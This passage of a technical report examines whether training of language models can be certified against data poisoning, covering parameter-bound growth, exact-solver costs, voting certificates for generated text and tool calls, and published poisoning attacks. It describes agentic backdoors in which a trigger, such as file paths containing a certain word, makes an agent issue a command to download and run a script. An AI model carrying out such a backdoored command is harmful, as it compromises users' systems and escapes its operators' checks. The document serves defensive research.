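The last row uses one unknown for the whole group, which can narrow the range of possible predictions considerably. Suppose a model trained with squared error predicts salaries from fixed features, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels plus a constant. The data include three women, whose salaries have weights 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 in the prediction for a new employee. If the records understate each woman's salary by a separate amount of up to $10,000, the corrected prediction could be anywhere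 from $2,000 lower to $4,000 higher. If they understate all three salaries by the same amount, the corrected prediction could be up to $2,000 higher but no lower.

MIBP-Cert would lose part of this advantage over a long run, because redrawing the box after each update discards the link between each value of s and the parameters it produced. The next update can therefore combine parameters from one value of s with labels from another. Solving the whole run as one problem, where feasible, would keep s the same throughout.

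With small modifications, AGT's interval method can handle simple patterns of error. For a one-sided error, the software replaces the label interval [y − ν, y + ν] with [y, y + ν]. For errors confined to one group, it allows changes only to that group's examples. Intervals cannot represent the constraint that every example in a group has the same error.

A stability certificate under these constraints shows that correcting the specified errors would not change the decision, but the decision could still be unfair. For example, a hiring model could reject a woman under every allowed correction of past salaries because it relies on a different biased feature. When a prediction cannot be certified, it may depend on records that the developer has reason to distrust, which is a reason to have a person review it.

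There is little evidence on certifying gradient-trained models against bias. Lorenz and colleagues name data bias as a natural cause of errors, and their definitions allow the certified property to be fairness, but their experiments test only whether predictions stay the same and are correct. Their closest test to bias used a small health survey and allowed for overly positive answers, which are errors in a known direction. Meyer and colleagues address social bias directly, but they give an exact analysis only for linear models trained on data with wrong labels.

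## Whether the training of a frontier model could be verified

The parameter bounds described so far cover small networks, or the last few layers of larger ones. Frontier models, the most capable models of their day, may have hundreds of billions of parameters and train for 100,000 updates or more. The case against certifying such a run rests on four claims: bounds compound over many updates, exact methods need too many variables, large training runs do not repeat exactly, and there is no agreed definition of "no backdoor" for a language model. Each claim has a reply, but most replies require giving up part of the goal.

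### Small growth over 100,000 updates

Suppose the parameter box widens by the same factor at every update. To keep total growth below a millionfold over 100,000 updates, that factor must be below about 1.00014. Even this limit is generous, because if the first poisoned batch leaves each weight uncertain by 0.00000001 and a typical weight is about 0.01 in size, millionfold growth makes the uncertainty as large as the weights.

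| Growth per update | Updates until the box is a million times wider |
|---|---|
| 10% | 145 |
| 1% | 1,390 |
| 0.1% | 13,800 |
| 0.0138% | 100,000 |

A lower learning rate does not solve the problem. In the growth recursion, the factor per update is 1 + αL. For interval subtraction on a quadratic loss, L is at least β, the curvature of the steepest direction, so with small steps αβT has to stay below about 13.8, where T is the number of updates. Gradient descent covers a share 1 − e^(−αλT) of the distance to the optimum along a direction with curvature λ. At the limit, that share is nearly 100% in the steepest direction, 13% in a direction 100 times flatter, and 1.4% in one 1,000 times flatter. The model would learn very little along the flat directions, however many updates the developer used.

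The best reply is that the growth comes from the box, not from training. When Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of real networks on slightly different data, the two networks in each pair drifted apart slowly, so a region with a better shape might stay small. The ball from stability theory stays small for convex losses, but that proof does not extend to deep networks.

A developer can also choose to certify only a late stage of fine-tuning. If the box grows 1% wider with each update, it is 2.7 times as wide after 100 updates. Such a certificate starts from the pretrained weights, so it does not cover any backdoor already in them.

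### Counting the variables in the exact problem

Solvers avoid most of this growth by treating many updates as one problem. In Sosnin and colleagues' formulation, the number of yes-or-no variables is roughly width × layers × batch size × updates, plus one for each training example. Take a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 1,000 examples:

10,000 × 100 × 1,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁴.

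Storing one candidate solution would take 12.5 terabytes at one bit per variable. A language model processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately, so examples of 1,000 tokens raise the number of variables to 10¹⁷. That count leaves out some operations, such as the softmax functions in attention layers. By comparison, the problems that MIBP-Cert solved on the half-circle data had about 2,200 yes-or-no variables each.

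Relaxing the problem removes the yes-or-no variables, but the example still needs about 10¹⁵ continuous variables if the solver keeps the products of weights and activations, or about 10¹⁸ if it replaces them with linear inequalities. Sosnin and colleagues suggest, as future work, bounding each training example's gradient separately, which produces small problems that computers can solve in parallel. Here that would mean two problems for each of 10¹⁰ weights and each of 10⁸ training examples, or 2 × 10¹⁸ in total.

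A certificate does not need the exact set of reachable parameters, and interval arithmetic would be possible for a frontier model, though it would take a lot of compute. But the bounds that are feasible to compute at that scale are the ones whose looseness compounds over training.

Another reply is to use the solver on a small part of the model. With a frozen backbone, a linear last layer and hinge loss, the solver needs only one yes-or-no variable for each example in each update, plus one per training example. A run of 100 updates on batches of 1,000 still needs at least 100,000 of these variables, about 45 times as many as in MIBP-Cert's problems. Sosnin and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on exact certification that larger problems are often intractable. They present their method as a proof of concept that can show where faster methods lose precision.

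### Runs that do not repeat

All of these certificates assume a fixed seed and a fixed order of examples. Large training runs break this assumption. Many processors each compute part of a gradient, and the order in which the software adds the parts can vary with timing. The order affects the sum because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The same data can therefore produce slightly different parameters.

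The certificates also assume that a replacement example takes the same place in the same batch as the original. But developers of language models often join documents end to end and cut the text into pieces of equal length. If an attacker's document is longer than the one it replaces, the pieces after it change too. Similarly, a poisoned document can cause a filter for near-duplicates to drop a clean one. Developers may also change the data or the learning rate partway through a run in response to its progress.

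Most of these problems have engineering solutions. A developer trains a frontier model once and needs a guarantee only for that run. The analyst can treat rounding as a small extra disturbance in every update, which increases the multiplier ρ in the growth formula but doesn't change the exponent. Using a hash to assign each document its own slot stops one document from moving the others. The developer can also fix in advance the rules for changing the data and settings.

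Reinforcement learning is harder to certify because the model generates its own training data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the last training stage rewarded the model for completing command-line tasks. Poison that changes the model also changes its attempts at these tasks, and the poisoning budget does not limit how many attempts change. Current certificates do not cover this case, so for now only the supervised stages could be certified.

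### Defining a backdoor in a language model

For an image classifier, an analyst can list the safe labels and limit the trigger to small changes in the pixels. Neither works for text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and responses of about 100 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ responses, too many for anyone to sort into safe and unsafe.

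Whether a response is harmful also depends on context. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* made the model issue a command that downloads and runs a script, and ordinary installation guides contain commands of the same form. One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and it worked equally well for paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. An analyst who defined triggers as rare strings would have missed this one.

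An analyst can avoid defining harm by requiring the output to be the same as it would have been without poisoning. Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. Stability is often too strict, because a change in the first word of an answer may not matter. They therefore define a second property, validity, under which poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. The best reply to the fourth premise is to certify a narrow property that one can state exactly, such as which tool an agent calls.

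### Certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker certify both properties by voting, as in DPA. They tune a separate copy of a pretrained model on each part of the fine-tuning data, and the copies vote on every token.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of an answer, with 10 votes for "Sorry", 8 for "I" and 2 for "Sure". An attacker who controls two votes can move them from "Sorry" to "I" and change the token. Making "Sure" win takes six votes, four from "Sorry" and two from "I", or five if "Sure" wins ties. Validity can therefore hold against a larger budget than stability. The paper's formula gives 7 because it also counts the two initial votes for "Sure". The error disappears when the harmful token has no initial votes.

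In a longer output, each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four have not changed. The guarantee for a whole passage is therefore the smallest of the guarantees for its tokens.

The largest experiment was on tool calls, in which an agent chooses an external program to run. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 and tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on each part. They counted any valid tool call other than the correct one as unsafe.

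| | Tuning all layers | Tuning the last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool chosen | 67% | 54% |
| Median number of changes needed to alter the call | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | About 25 seconds |

Without any tuning, the model chose the correct tool 40% of the time and answered in 0.3 seconds. Running the 500 models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware. Training them all took less than two hours on one GPU.

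The median certificate of 249 changes is almost the maximum of 250 that 500 votes allow, and it equals about 0.5% of the training set. As in DPA, replacing an example can count as two changes, so the median certificate may cover only about 124 replaced examples. The certificate also does not show whether the chosen tool is the right one, and the vote chose the wrong tool in a third of cases.

The other experiments concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Here Ghitu and Wicker used 20 parts, so no certificate for a single prompt can cover more than 10 changes. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify for each budget. "Exact wording" is the length of the opening that poisoning cannot change. "Harmful answer" is the length over which poisoning cannot make the vote follow a given harmful answer, even if the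 model has already written that answer up to that point.

| Model and guarantee | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters: exact wording | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmful answer, one prompt | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Harmful answer, prompts certified jointly | 26.1 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters: exact wording | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
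| Harmful answer, one prompt | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Harmful answer, prompts certified jointly | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters: exact wording | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Harmful answer, one prompt | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| Harmful answer, prompts certified jointly | 26.6 | 25.9 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.2 |

The figures for exact wording come from the best of three voting rules, a run-off in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens. With nine changes, the certificate for exact wording covers about one token. Joint certification gives much longer guarantees because the attacker has to spread one budget over 100 prompts. However, it shows only that a certain share of the prompts is safe, without identifying which ones, so it is less useful to someone who asked one particular question.

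Some of the certified length may come from stock refusals. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases were often easier to certify than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker say this is because the models tend to fall back on standard sentences, especially when each has little training data. Models that all give the same refusal are easy to certify but not very useful.

Voting also helped far beyond the certified budgets. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data, every part very probably contained poison, so the certificates no longer applied. Voting still reduced the attack's success in every comparison, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training, but their experiments on the two methods used different numbers of parts and very different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate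 the effect of the training method.

These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. The 500 tool-calling models share the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could control all 500 votes.

### How little poison large models need

These budgets are small compared with the number of poisoned examples in recent attacks. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their pretraining attack at every model size they tested. When they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 similarly had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed.

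Later attacks needed more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in tool calls across 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the training set was poisoned. Successful installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The table compares the attacks with the certified budgets.

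| Result | Model size | Poisoned or changed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: exact worst case, by Sosnin and colleagues | Linear, 100 training points | 5 flipped labels |
| Certified: preference training, by Ghitu and Wicker | 1 to 4 billion parameters | Up to 9 |
| Certified: tool calls, by Ghitu and Wicker | 1 billion | 249 (median) |
| Attack on pretraining, by Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | 250 succeeded, 100 failed |
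| Attack on fine-tuning, in *SilentCall* | 4 billion | Common from about 1,000 |
| Attack on pretraining, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 4 billion | 2,500 had a weak effect |

The certificate covers fine-tuning examples but not the pretraining documents used in the attack, so the similar figures of 249 and 250 do not mean that certificates have nearly caught up with attacks.

The evidence from the last attack is also limited. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the finished agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts that contained the trigger. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, the same kind of backdoor worked on 20% of prompts.

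In the same paper, larger models were more vulnerable. At 0.1% poison, the backdoor triggered by file paths worked on 13% of prompts in the model with 600 million parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but have not tested this. Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, and did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

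Even so, the results limit what any certificate can prove. In Souly and colleagues' runs, 250 documents installed the backdoor, so no sound method could certify those runs as free of it at a budget of 250. The largest certifiable budget is below that, and possibly far below, because a cleverer attacker might succeed with fewer documents than the 100 that failed. Ordinary pretraining appears to be insecure against an attacker with a few hundred documents, so a certificate at that budget requires a different way of training, not just tighter bounds.

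Voting is the most developed option. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents requires at least 500 separately pretrained models, and with exactly 500, all of them have to agree. If they divide a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, each gets 20 billion. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which Souly and colleagues followed, each model would have 1 billion parameters, compared with 500 billion for a single model trained on the whole corpus. If the lethal dose conjecture is true, other training methods can improve on this trade-off only by a constant factor.

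Developers could also design a single training run to be certifiable, but no experiment has measured how the necessary changes, such as fewer updates and clipped gradients, would affect a large language model.

### Proponents and critics of provable guarantees

The best-known proposals for provably safe advanced AI do not try to verify training. Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves whether the system meets the specification. According to a summary in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a powerful system's outputs would pass through these three parts before affecting the world. If that worked, the verifier would reject a harmful action proposed by a poisoned model.

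The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes replacing the trained network with code that can be proved correct. In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network to add numbers, and an automated tool extracted the network's learned algorithm as Python code. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. Once such a proof exists, it no longer matters how the network was trained. The talk also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is.

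Critics doubt that the mathematical descriptions can be good enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could not get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. It adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where scientists do not yet know what much of human RNA does, and calls the modelling that some proposals require "wildly past the state of the art". It supports using AI to write formally verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because a developer who built only such software could not compete with developers of general systems.

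The objection about the physical world does not apply to most of the work on training, because a training run is a computation whose rules and starting point the developer knows exactly. Bounding its parameters does not require a model of chemistry. The objection does apply to the last step, specifying which outputs are harmful. The objection about competitiveness also applies, since a developer who replaced one 500-billion-parameter model with 500 small ones would probably fall behind.

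Better tools for finding proofs would help with only some of these problems. They might find a region of parameters that stays small over many updates, but they cannot prove that a training run is safe from 250 poisoned documents if those documents can compromise it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends controlling which sources enter the training data, but describes checking an agent's actions before they take effect as more practical. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only listed commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. Guaranteed Safe AI also puts a check between the model and the world, but here the check only has to recognise dangerous commands, which are much easier to specify than harmful effects in general.
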